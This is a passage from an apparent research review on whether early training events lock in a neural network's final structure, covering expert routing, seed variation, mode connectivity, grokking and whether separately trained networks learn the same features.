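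This feedback can amplify a small early advantage. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) describes an idealised model in which better experts receive more tokens and experts with more tokens improve faster. In the two-expert case, even a tiny initial lead results in one expert receiving every token. *VER* (2025), which uses experts to process images for robots, reports that its router can settle early on an essentially arbitrary set of experts that depends on the random seed. The choice is then hard to reverse because the inactive experts hardly learn. To counter this, the researchers start with every expert active and gradually reduce the number.

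Developers of language models usually prevent such a collapse by balancing the experts' loads, often by adding a penalty during training. The penalty also weakens the link between router and expert, because it changes the router's weights for every expert on every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the balancing method. The average similarity between the router's directions for different experts, where 1 means identical, was 0.57–0.63 with the penalty and 0.13–0.32 with a balancing method that sends no gradient to the router.

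Even with balanced loads, routing settles early. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model whose router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the router's choices matched those of the final model, compared with 12.5% for random routing. After 40%, up to about 80% matched. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) found over 70% agreement in most layers by the midpoint of training. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) found similar early settling in two smaller models, and that its speed depends on the formula that turns the router's scores into weights.

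According to *Ban&Pick* (2025), routers settle on which experts to use before the experts have matured. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) links this early settling to overfitting, in which experts learn the training examples too specifically. Routing stabilised early in all the paper's mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that each expert keeps training on nearly the same small share of the tokens and can then overfit when the data repeats. Small mixture-of-experts models clearly deteriorated when the data repeated four times, while ordinary models that used as many weights per token did so at eight. Greater expert specialisation was correlated with more overfitting, but this does not prove that early routing was the cause.

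Early settling does not establish lock-in either, because every router might converge early on the same natural division of the tokens and keep it. As with attention heads, a division that differs only in how the experts are numbered does not count as an alternative. To test for lock-in, researchers could reassign some groups of tokens partway through training, let the experts adapt, and see whether the router returns to its old division or keeps the new one.

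### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found cooperation and competition in the same network. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with two layers of attention heads. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the third character's label.

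The network could label the third character in two ways. With a matching strategy, it finds the earlier character that resembles the third and copies its label. With a memory strategy, it retrieves the label that has always gone with that class, then finds that label in the sequence and copies it. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences, so that matching would give the swapped label and memory would give the usual one.

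The network relied mostly on matching at first, but memory gradually replaced it between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The second layer, which copies the label, hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers put that layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved almost as it had with the original weights at every point after the initial plateau. The first layer changed instead, as its heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one.

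The strategies cooperate through the second layer they share. On data that only matching could solve, a new network stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly if the researchers gave it the finished second layer from the original run and kept that layer fixed. Matching might have helped shape that layer, so they repeated the test with second layers from a run in which only memory could work. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences helped, while earlier and later ones did not. Learning one strategy can therefore build a part that another needs, but the part stops helping once it becomes too specialised. These experiments show that memory can help matching, but not that matching helps memory, which mutual reinforcement would also require.

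The strategies also compete for the first layer. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the memory-only run and continued training on data that allowed both strategies. Matching appeared briefly and then faded when training resumed from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when training resumed from late ones. This does not show lock-in, because memory was the better strategy on these data and the network would have settled on it anyway. The earlier training affected only whether matching appeared temporarily.

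In a small mathematical model of the two strategies, with shared parts and a penalty for using both, the strategy that formed faster should last if both were equally good in the long run. The researchers therefore made the matching character in the sequence identical to the third one, which makes matching easier without changing the memory strategy. Matching then persisted, both in the small network and in a 12-layer one. The same data could be used for a fairer test of lock-in by starting with a network that has a fully formed memory strategy. If that network kept the memory strategy, even though new networks settle on matching, the head start would probably be the reason.

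## How far early training decides the final model

In a two-layer network, researchers can give one strategy a head start and see whether that strategy lasts. Pretraining a large language model costs too much to repeat for every early event that might matter, so the evidence for large models comes from four cheaper kinds of experiment. Each can meet only some of the tests for lock-in.

| Experiment | Can it find a workable alternative? | Can it establish early selection? | Can it establish persistence under a changed pressure? |
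|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run with other seeds | Yes, if the runs do equally well but differ inside | Only in part, because the seed also sets the order of the later data | No |
| Copy a run partway and train the copies differently | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, by varying when the copying happens | Only if the copies also get a push |
| Follow one run through its checkpoints | No | No | No, but it can reveal that an early arrangement did not last |
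| Change the data or their order | Yes | Yes, if the same change has less effect late in training | Yes, if the data change again later |

The fourth test is whether removing one partner frees the other. None of the experiments below tests this, because none removes a feature or its readout during training and then tracks the other.

### Training again with other seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured how much the runs' predictions differed on 4,662 tokens of text. If two models give a possible next token *s* the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the divergence between them is

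D(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

This is 0 when the models agree completely. The average divergence between runs went through four phases.

| Steps | What the models predict | How alike the runs are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Every token is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Common tokens are likelier, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Context starts to matter | Falls sharply |
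| 2,000 to the end | Models also exploit patterns from much earlier in the text | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

The runs of the smallest models never became alike again. They ended training about as far apart as they had started.

Every model's predictions kept improving, even while the runs' predictions were diverging from each other. Suppose, for example, that the next word is always *is* or *are*, and *is* has a probability of 90% in one context and 10% in another. Two models that ignore context give it 50% in both. Then one model learns the first context and the other learns the second. Each model's average divergence from the true probabilities falls from 0.53 to 0.27 bits, but the models' divergence from each other rises from 0 to 0.63 bits. Once each has learned the other context too, their predictions match again. The third phase may therefore mean only that different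 runs learn the same things in a different order.

The larger models' predictions slowly came back into agreement across runs, which counts against early training having a lasting effect on what they predict. This is weaker evidence about their circuits, since the ten runs of Pythia-410m mostly predicted the right verb but ended with their leading attention heads in different layers. Runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as *the*, but on rare words they ended further apart than they had begun. Chance may matter more for rare words because the training data contains few examples of each. The text sample was small and entirely English, and the earliest phases overlap with the warm-up, when the training steps gradually get larger.

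Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained these runs for *PolyPythias*, compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If four answers are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect that kappa peaked early because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers. That kappa did not rise again is consistent with Fehlauer and colleagues' result, because models with similar probabilities can still choose different answers when two options are almost equally likely.

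Two of the 45 new runs, both of the 410-million-weight model, had sudden setbacks and ended with unusually low scores. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. Yet van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final performance from its weight statistics until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of the two failed runs among the five they used at that size.

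Seeds change the individual starting weights but not their overall size. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied that size in networks that classify small photographs. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every network learned more than 99.5% of the training examples, but accuracy on new photographs ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was about 4 points. The gap disappeared under a standard recipe for these networks, which combined larger steps with weight decay and altered copies of the photographs.

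Weight decay helps to explain the difference. With step size η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ before adding what the network learns. After many steps, the share of the starting value that remains is about

e^(−λ Ση)

where Ση is the sum of all the step sizes. If η and λ are both 0.01, about 37% remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. Without decay, this way of forgetting doesn't exist, however long training lasts. The gap under small steps is therefore a case of inertia, since the networks already fitted their training data.

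### Splitting a run in two

To find out when a run becomes committed, researchers can train a network to step *k*, copy it, and give the two copies the same data in different orders. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced a way to compare the results. If the copies end with weights W₁ and W₂, the networks on the straight line between them have the weights

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

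with α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is close to 0, the copies are linearly connected, which researchers take to mean that they ended in the same region. Copies made at the start of training usually end with a barrier between them. After a short period of shared training, they usually don't.

Two networks can work the same way and still have a barrier between them. For example, two networks might each have two hidden neurons and output a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. In the first network, both of neuron 1's weights are 1 and both of neuron 2's are 0. The second network swaps the two neurons. Both networks output 1, but halfway between them every weight is 0.5, so the output is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This barrier comes entirely from how the neurons are numbered. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that renumbering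 neurons to match can nearly remove the barrier between independently trained networks. A barrier alone therefore cannot meet the first test.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a control in which researchers copied two separate runs at the same point in training, then gave the copies the same later data in the same order. Copies from different runs were not linearly connected, and the strongest directions in their weights agreed poorly. Shared later training therefore did not make the networks match, though differences in how their neurons are numbered could again account for much of the mismatch.

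It is hard to tell from the weights what forms in the shared period. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained an image network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their values at an earlier step and trained the smaller network again. With 16.8% of the weights left, the smaller network could match the full one if the weights were reset to step 500 or later, but not to step 0. Shuffling the step-500 weights within each layer removed this advantage, so it depended on which connection had which weight. However, the researchers could roughly reproduce the advantage by first training on blurred images or on a task without the usual labels, though this took about 32 times as long. The early phase may therefore be more like preparation that most runs need than a choice between alternatives.

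Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most sensitive version of the experiment in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They trained two copies of an image network with the same starting weights and data order, but at one moment added a disturbance of size 10⁻⁷ to one copy's weights. In the VGG-16 network, a disturbance before about step 2,500 led to a large barrier between the copies and to different answers on test images, while a later one had little effect. In ResNet-20, this cutoff fell between steps 100 and 500. After the cutoff, the network kept changing, but within a much narrower range of directions.

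This is strong evidence that tiny early events can change where an image network ends up, but weaker evidence that they determine which solution it learns. The copies gave different answers, which renumbering cannot explain. But Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that two runs on the same data typically disagree about as often as either is wrong, so the copies may have learned the same features and made different mistakes. A disturbance of 10⁻⁷ is also too small to test persistence, since it doesn't push a trained network towards any particular alternative.

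*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the noise in training might hold a network in its region. The error can stay low all the way between two copies but curve more steeply in the middle, and the noise tends to push a network away from steep curves. The barriers this creates persisted for copies made later than the last ones with an error barrier. This push would return a network to its region after a small disturbance, which lock-in requires but inertia does not. But it comes from the shape of the whole error surface, so it need not involve any mutual support between a feature and its readout.

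### Following one run

Checkpoints make it possible to see which parts of a model change and when. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the last step of a language model's computation, where the model compares its final activations *h* with a list of weights *w* for each token. The token's score is the product h · w, so between two checkpoints it changes by

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

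The score can therefore rise because the activations changed, because this readout changed, or because both did.

In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Word meaning became detectable in the readout at around the same time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160m, simple classifiers could recognise all 35 tested word categories, such as animals, from the readout's weights. In the larger OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most 1–3% of the way through training, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

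Some of the measured early change depends on which checkpoint the analysis starts from. He and colleagues used a variant of the crosscoder that learns its features from the readout's weights instead of from activations. In Pythia-1b, 24% of these features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Most of the features that seemed to disappear may therefore come from the very start of training, when the model is still close to its random initialization.

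The readout also developed later than the feature it reads. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9b's training, a classifier could almost always tell from the final activations whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A feature can therefore form before this particular readout uses it, perhaps because other predictions already depend on it. The link is tighter in the simplest model of a feature and its readout, where the feature cannot be learned without the readout.

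To test whether an early difference in the readout matters later, He et al. trained small models from the same starting weights and varied only how fast the readout learned. At an early point, the model with the fastest readout had an error 2.08 nats (a unit like the bit) lower than the model with the slowest. By the end, all the models were within 0.06 nats of one another. The faster readout mostly reduced the error sooner. However, they ran each speed only once, and similar errors do not prove that the final representations were the same.

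A burst of early change is poor evidence of lock-in, because any learner that has the most to correct at the start will change most then, even if every run leads to the same result. Developers also lower the learning rate, which scales each update, as training goes on. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the encoding of linguistic information moved between checkpoints in the Pythia runs. The movement peaked at about step 2,000, just after the warm-up, and then declined roughly in line with the learning rate. Representations may therefore be stable late in training only because the updates are small.

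A model can keep changing internally after it has learned to do a task well. In the crosscoder study of agreement, Bayazit and colleagues found that OLMo-1b's accuracy was nearly flat after 33 billion tokens, but the activations in its middle layer kept changing until 3 trillion. In Pythia-1b, many of the features that mattered most for agreement were specific to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens or the one at 286 billion, although the model did about equally well at both. One feature, which responded to *man*, mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly mattered at 4 billion, and mattered again at 286 billion.

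The multilingual model BLOOM-1b at first had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. Later, other features responded to the same kind of word in several languages. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens of training, the features most important for agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to overlap more, while performance stayed similar. These results count against the idea that individual features persist from early training. However, each crosscoder covered only one layer, and the researchers estimated the features' influence instead of removing each one to measure it.

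Other parts of a model do settle early. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as *lamb* in *marinated lamb* and *friendly lamb*. The 14-million-weight model came close to its final performance by step 2,000, as two attention heads learned to attend to the word that settles the meaning. But this model explained only 15% of the variation in people's judgments of meaning, compared with about 60% for the best model. Larger models kept improving well after step 2,000. Limited capacity explains the small model's early plateau at least as well as lock-in does.

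### Changing the data

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) varied what small transformers were trained on first. They wrote artificial grammars, including one that resembles Python's, and picked out a part of each grammar that could generate strings on its own. Some models trained on the full grammar throughout. Others trained on only the part for the first 10 or 20 passes, then on the full grammar, with the same total amount of training. Each condition was run with 30 random seeds.

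Early training on part of the grammar had a lasting effect. The researchers compared runs using a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores how neurons are numbered. In two-layer models that began with 20 passes over that part, the attention layers of different runs had an average similarity of 0.303 on strings from the full grammar, compared with 0.249 without this early training. The other layers became slightly less similar, at 0.511 compared with 0.535. The early training lowered the final error only in very small models.

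For the second test, this is better evidence than a comparison of seeds, because the researchers chose the early event and the later data came from the same grammar. The experiment still lacks a control in which models see the part alone at the end of training, which would show whether the timing matters. The runs were also more similar to each other, so early data can reduce the influence of the seed.

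Data seen late in pretraining can also have a lasting effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose pretraining had ended with different data. After fine-tuning, the models were matched on standard tests of how well they followed instructions, refused harmful requests and performed other tasks, but they still responded differently to identical further training. Path dependence in language models is therefore not confined to the first few thousand steps. Early data can also do harm. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models that spent the first half of training on other data ended with a substantially higher error on English.

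Data that fit two rules equally well would make a sharper test. Suppose that in every training sentence the subject is also the noun nearest the verb. A model could then learn that the verb agrees with the subject (a hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun (a linear rule). Sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here" fit only the hierarchical rule, so adding more of them should make models more likely to learn it. If there are so few that the rule a model learns depends on its random seed, both rules are workable, and researchers can measure how many such sentences it takes to make a model that has learned the linear rule switch. If it takes many more than would have prevented the model from learning the linear rule in the first place, that rule has locked in.

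Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, used a design close to this one, with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer with the name it has seen more often (France), the name in a fixed position in the question, or the country with the larger area (Brazil). The researchers trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text and different amounts of added practice, and worked out which strategy best predicted the models' answers at each checkpoint.

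| Practice sentences in the data | Strategies in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct comparison |
| 1% | Frequency, then the correct comparison |

The frequency strategy peaked at about step 200 and had mostly faded by step 1,000, whatever the amount of practice. It was much weaker when the researchers evened out how often each country appeared. Even models that learned the correct comparison showed a trace of it, since they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

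The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on natural text. The 13-billion-weight model switched from relying on position to making the correct comparison after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-weight model did so after about 400 billion. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights relied on position throughout training. Early training may have locked them in, or they may lack the capacity to learn the comparison from so few examples, as Chan and colleagues think. To separate these explanations, researchers could add practice sentences to the training of a model that already relies on position, and compare it with one trained on them from the start.

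### When a late solution displaces an early one

Grokking is a striking case of such a replacement. In a typical experiment, a small network learns clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2) from some of the possible sums. It soon gets all the training sums right by memorizing them, but does little better than guessing on the others. Much later, although the training data have not changed, it starts to get the others right too. The general method that replaces memorization may form more gradually than the correct answers appear. In work by Neel Nanda and others, cited by He and colleagues, internal structure formed before the behavior it supports.

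A version of the two-pathway model explains how a solution that seems settled can give way. One pathway memorises and the other applies a general rule. Each has two equal weights, with products *u* and *v*. The general pathway gets twice as much output from the same weights, so the error on the training data is e = 1 − u − 2v. With weight decay of strength λ, the products change at the rates

u′ = 2u(e − λ)

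v′ = 2v(2e − λ)

With weight decay λ = 0.01 and starting values of *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.000001, the memorising pathway supplies about 98% of the output by time 3.5. The error then settles near 0.01, where *u* stops growing. But *v* still grows by about 2% per unit of time, because the remaining error has a stronger effect on the general pathway. The ratio v/u² starts at 0.0001 and grows exactly as exp(2λt), reaching 1 at about time 460, when the two pathways contribute about equally. After that, the general pathway takes over. Halving the weight decay doubles this time, and without any weight decay the memorising pathway stays dominant permanently.

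With three weights in each pathway rather than two, weight decay can lock in memorisation, much as it locked in the leading pathway when both pathways were equally good. The general pathway gains on the memorising one only if its weights are more than half as large. With the same starting products as in the two-weight case, its weights are only about 2% as large, so it never catches up, although it would last if it ever took over.

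During an ordinary training run, a permanent strategy can look the same as one that is slow to change. At time 100, both networks rely almost entirely on memorisation, but only one will ever change. The position strategy in the smaller OLMo-2 models could likewise be permanent or slow to change. Longer training might show it being slowly replaced, but if it didn't, researchers would still have to temporarily boost the correct comparison and see whether it survived after the boost ended.

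## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

If early events select one of several workable arrangements, separately trained networks should often end up with different ones. Many researchers expect them to end up alike, an idea called universality. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks learn similar features and circuits on similar tasks. They had found that the early layers of many image networks contain the same detectors, such as curve detectors, built from analogous circuits.

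In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong from weak universality. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The weak version leaves room for lock-in, because chance could still determine which features a network learns.

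### Four kinds of agreement

| What agrees | How researchers check |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Compare the networks' outputs on the same inputs |
| Geometry | Compare which inputs produce similar activations, or how far apart the activations lie |
| Features | Pair up individual neurons or directions and count the close matches |
| Circuits | Work out each network's method from its weights, or compare the parts and connections it relies on |

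Two networks can encode the same information without having matching neurons. For example, network A might have one neuron for an animal's size and another for how dangerous it is, while network B has one for size plus danger and another for size minus danger, both divided by √2.

| | A: size | A: danger | B: sum | B: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Cow | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
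| Wasp | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Snail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between any two animals is the same in both networks. For instance, the tiger is 1 from the cow and 1.41 from the snail. Any score based on these distances would be perfect, yet no neuron in B correlates above 0.71 with a neuron in A. Later weights in B could still recover size by adding the activations of its two neurons. The networks therefore hold the same information, but whether they have the same features depends on which directions their readouts use.

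Circuits are harder to compare, because one network may use several for what looks like a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often failed to explain the same model's behavior on another. A difference between two networks' circuits is therefore little evidence that the networks learned different things unless it is larger than the differences within each network.

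### Pictures and captions

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is mainly about geometry. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. To test it, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture they found the *k* = 10 others with the most similar activations, did the same for the captions, and counted how many of the ten were the same:

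overlap = average of (shared neighbors / k)

Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pictures. One pair of models scored 0.135 on the original set, so they shared between one and two of the ten neighbors. The score fell to 0.008 when the set grew to 15 million pictures. In a small set, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large set, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within those categories. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, kept their agreement as the set grew.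 These pairs matter more for lock-in because both models learned from the same kind of data.

Two networks can also give each input the same nearest neighbor but place the inputs at different distances. For example, three inputs might lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one network, and at 0, 1 and 100 in the other. A stricter measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' full tables of similarities between inputs.

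*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores rise with network size even when the networks share nothing. In a very wide network, random activations all lie about equally far apart, so two unrelated tables can look alike. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the highest-scoring pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network and measuring how high the score could get by chance. After this correction, the apparent convergence in CKA largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which inputs were neighbors.

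Replying to these critics in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. For example, keeping *k* at 10 as the set grows restricts the comparison to closer and closer neighbors. They also found that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared language models at a fixed depth, CKA still rose with model size after the correction. It is therefore unsettled whether the overall geometry converges.

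Shi and colleagues also give one reason why separate runs may produce different distances. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one set of weights and reconstructs it with another. If the compressing weights double one feature, the reconstructing weights can halve it without changing the output. The task therefore does not fix the distances in the middle layer, and they depend on the training procedure. The proof covers only this simple model, and results from ordinary trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

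The example also shows that parts can depend on each other without being locked in. Changing the feature or its readout alone would add error, but the two can change together without adding any. A network could therefore drift gradually from one arrangement to another while the parts fit each other closely throughout.

### Translating between models

Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, which search engines can compare with the vectors of other texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's without showing it the same text embedded by both models. They trained it to produce vectors that were indistinguishable from the second model's own, matched the originals when translated back, and preserved the similarities between texts.

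Across the 20 combinations of five models, the translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases, depending on the combination. Without translation, 14 of the 20 combinations scored 0%. Translation was less reliable on unfamiliar text, and for one combination accuracy fell from 84% on ordinary questions and answers to 1% on hospital records. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

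The result is hard to explain unless the models arrange texts in closely related ways. But the translator can rotate and bend the space, so it could translate between the two animal networks even though their neurons differ. The result also doesn't show whether shared geometry was the only workable outcome, because the models all learned from large collections of text with similar training objectives.

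### Developing in the same order

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a language model, each with a different random seed. The model had 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. For each head, they estimated whether its weights supported or opposed the prediction of a given token. Tokens with similar results across all 16 heads appeared close together on a two-dimensional map. In all four runs, the maps developed similarly and placed word endings, numbers and repeated phrases in similar positions. Different heads handled the repeated phrases in different runs.

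However, the runs could differ in only a few ways. This kind of model continues a repeated phrase by combining an attention head in the first layer with one in the second, so most of the variation could be in how the heads are numbered. Deeper models, such as the ten runs of Pythia-410m, can differ in more ways.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied the behavior of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They tested checkpoints on 91 tasks, including simple ones, such as turning *run* into *running*, and combined ones, such as turning *run* into *RUNNING*. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when the model first got 80% of the answers right. They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation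 averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Two models from the same developer, one trained mainly on natural language and the other with more code, had a correlation of 0.87.

The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach that fraction without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best translation score is 10% reaches half of its best at 5%.

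Networks can learn tasks in the same order without learning the same features, since easy tasks may come before hard ones in any network that can learn both. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task came no earlier than its component tasks, which suggests that some skills build on others. But the component skills don't depend on the combined ones in return, so this is not mutual reinforcement.

### Several ways to do clock arithmetic

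The clearest differences between runs appear in small networks whose methods researchers can work out in full. Chughtai and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In clock arithmetic, a simple example, a network can represent each hour as an angle, add two angles, and convert the sum back to an hour.

On a 12-hour clock with 30° per hour, 9 + 5 gives 270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The method also works with 150° per hour. Then 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 30°, and their total of 300° is again the position of 2. For *n* hours, the score for a possible answer *c* is

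score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

This score is highest when *c* is the correct answer. The frequency *k* is 1 when each hour is a turn of 30° and 5 when each is a turn of 150°. A network can use several frequencies at once and add up their scores.

Chughtai and colleagues found a general form of this method for every group and in every type of network they studied. Networks trained from different random seeds varied in which components they used, how many they used, and the order in which those components formed. In one network that learned to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, one component appeared after about 250 passes through the data and another after about 50,000.

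The frequencies that networks learn from different seeds are workable alternatives, as lock-in requires, because renumbering the neurons cannot turn frequency 1 into frequency 5. Early selection would also explain the variation, since the frequencies may compete as the pathways in the two-pathway model do. But differences between seeds do not show whether a network would return to its own frequencies if it were pushed away from them.

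Later researchers questioned whether Chughtai and colleagues had correctly identified the method these networks use. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts elements into sets called cosets. On a clock, for example, the hours that leave the same remainder when divided by 4 form a coset. To add 9 and 5, note that both leave a remainder of 1, so their sum must leave a remainder of 2 and can only be 2, 6 or 10. Divided by 3, they leave remainders of 0 and 2, so the sum must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Only 2 is on both lists. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed much of the networks' structure and offers an account that combines them. It fits a large fraction of the networks, but many others do not follow it.

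Two circuits for clock arithmetic, the clock and the pizza, are also usually treated as distinct. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains the difference. A clock circuit adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines, whereas a pizza circuit adds the two points on the circle. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the method with remainders.

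So whether two networks have the same circuit depends on how abstractly researchers describe it. A shared abstract method does not rule out lock-in, because gradient descent acts on the weights. Two networks could both work with remainders and still be unable to switch to each other's frequencies.

### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues compared networks from an evolutionary search with networks trained by gradient descent. They call the two kinds of internal organization unified factored and fractured entangled. A unified network represents related things together and keeps independent things apart, while a fractured one does the reverse. To draw a symmetrical face, for example, a unified network might work out one eye and mirror it, while a fractured network might work out each eye separately and mix the left one with the shape of the chin. The finished pictures could be identical.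 *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that the difference shows only when someone intervenes, for instance by changing the weights that control one eye.

This is a strong objection to inferring shared features from shared behavior, at least for networks that draw a single image. It also shows that networks can agree even though an alternative exists. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), unified representations are rare among those that solve a given problem, and most current training methods are likely to produce fractured ones. If every run of gradient descent produces a fractured representation, the cause may be the method itself rather than an early event that could have gone differently. Larger networks may also be better organized than these single-image networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) cites recent work by Cammarata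 that suggests network representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

### When the tool varies

Most comparisons of features in large models rely on sparse autoencoders, which start from random weights, so two of them can find different features in the same network. Paulo and Belrose measured this by training sparse autoencoders with different seeds on the same data. They paired up the features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between its two directions was above 0.7. In large sparse autoencoders, only about 30% matched. This result is not evidence for or against universality, because the sparse autoencoders were all trained on the same network.

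*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with a very small sparse autoencoder for steps in a model's reasoning. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared seeds at three sizes on one Google embedding model.

| Study | Features in the sparse autoencoder | Matched between seeds |
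|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | 54.5% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that a network's activations are built from a fixed set of features, and that a sparse autoencoder that can learn only a limited number of them finds the most common first. Larger autoencoders also find rarer features, which may be harder to find consistently. As this theory predicts, about 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a match in each of five larger ones.

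The match rate also depends on how long the tool trains and how strict the test is. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the overlap between seeds at a stricter cutoff of 0.9 had reached 20% after 200 million activations and was still rising. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes 21 sparse autoencoders for each layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and finds that stable features are more common in later layers. Features that match in direction may still function differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing each one has the same effect on the network's output.

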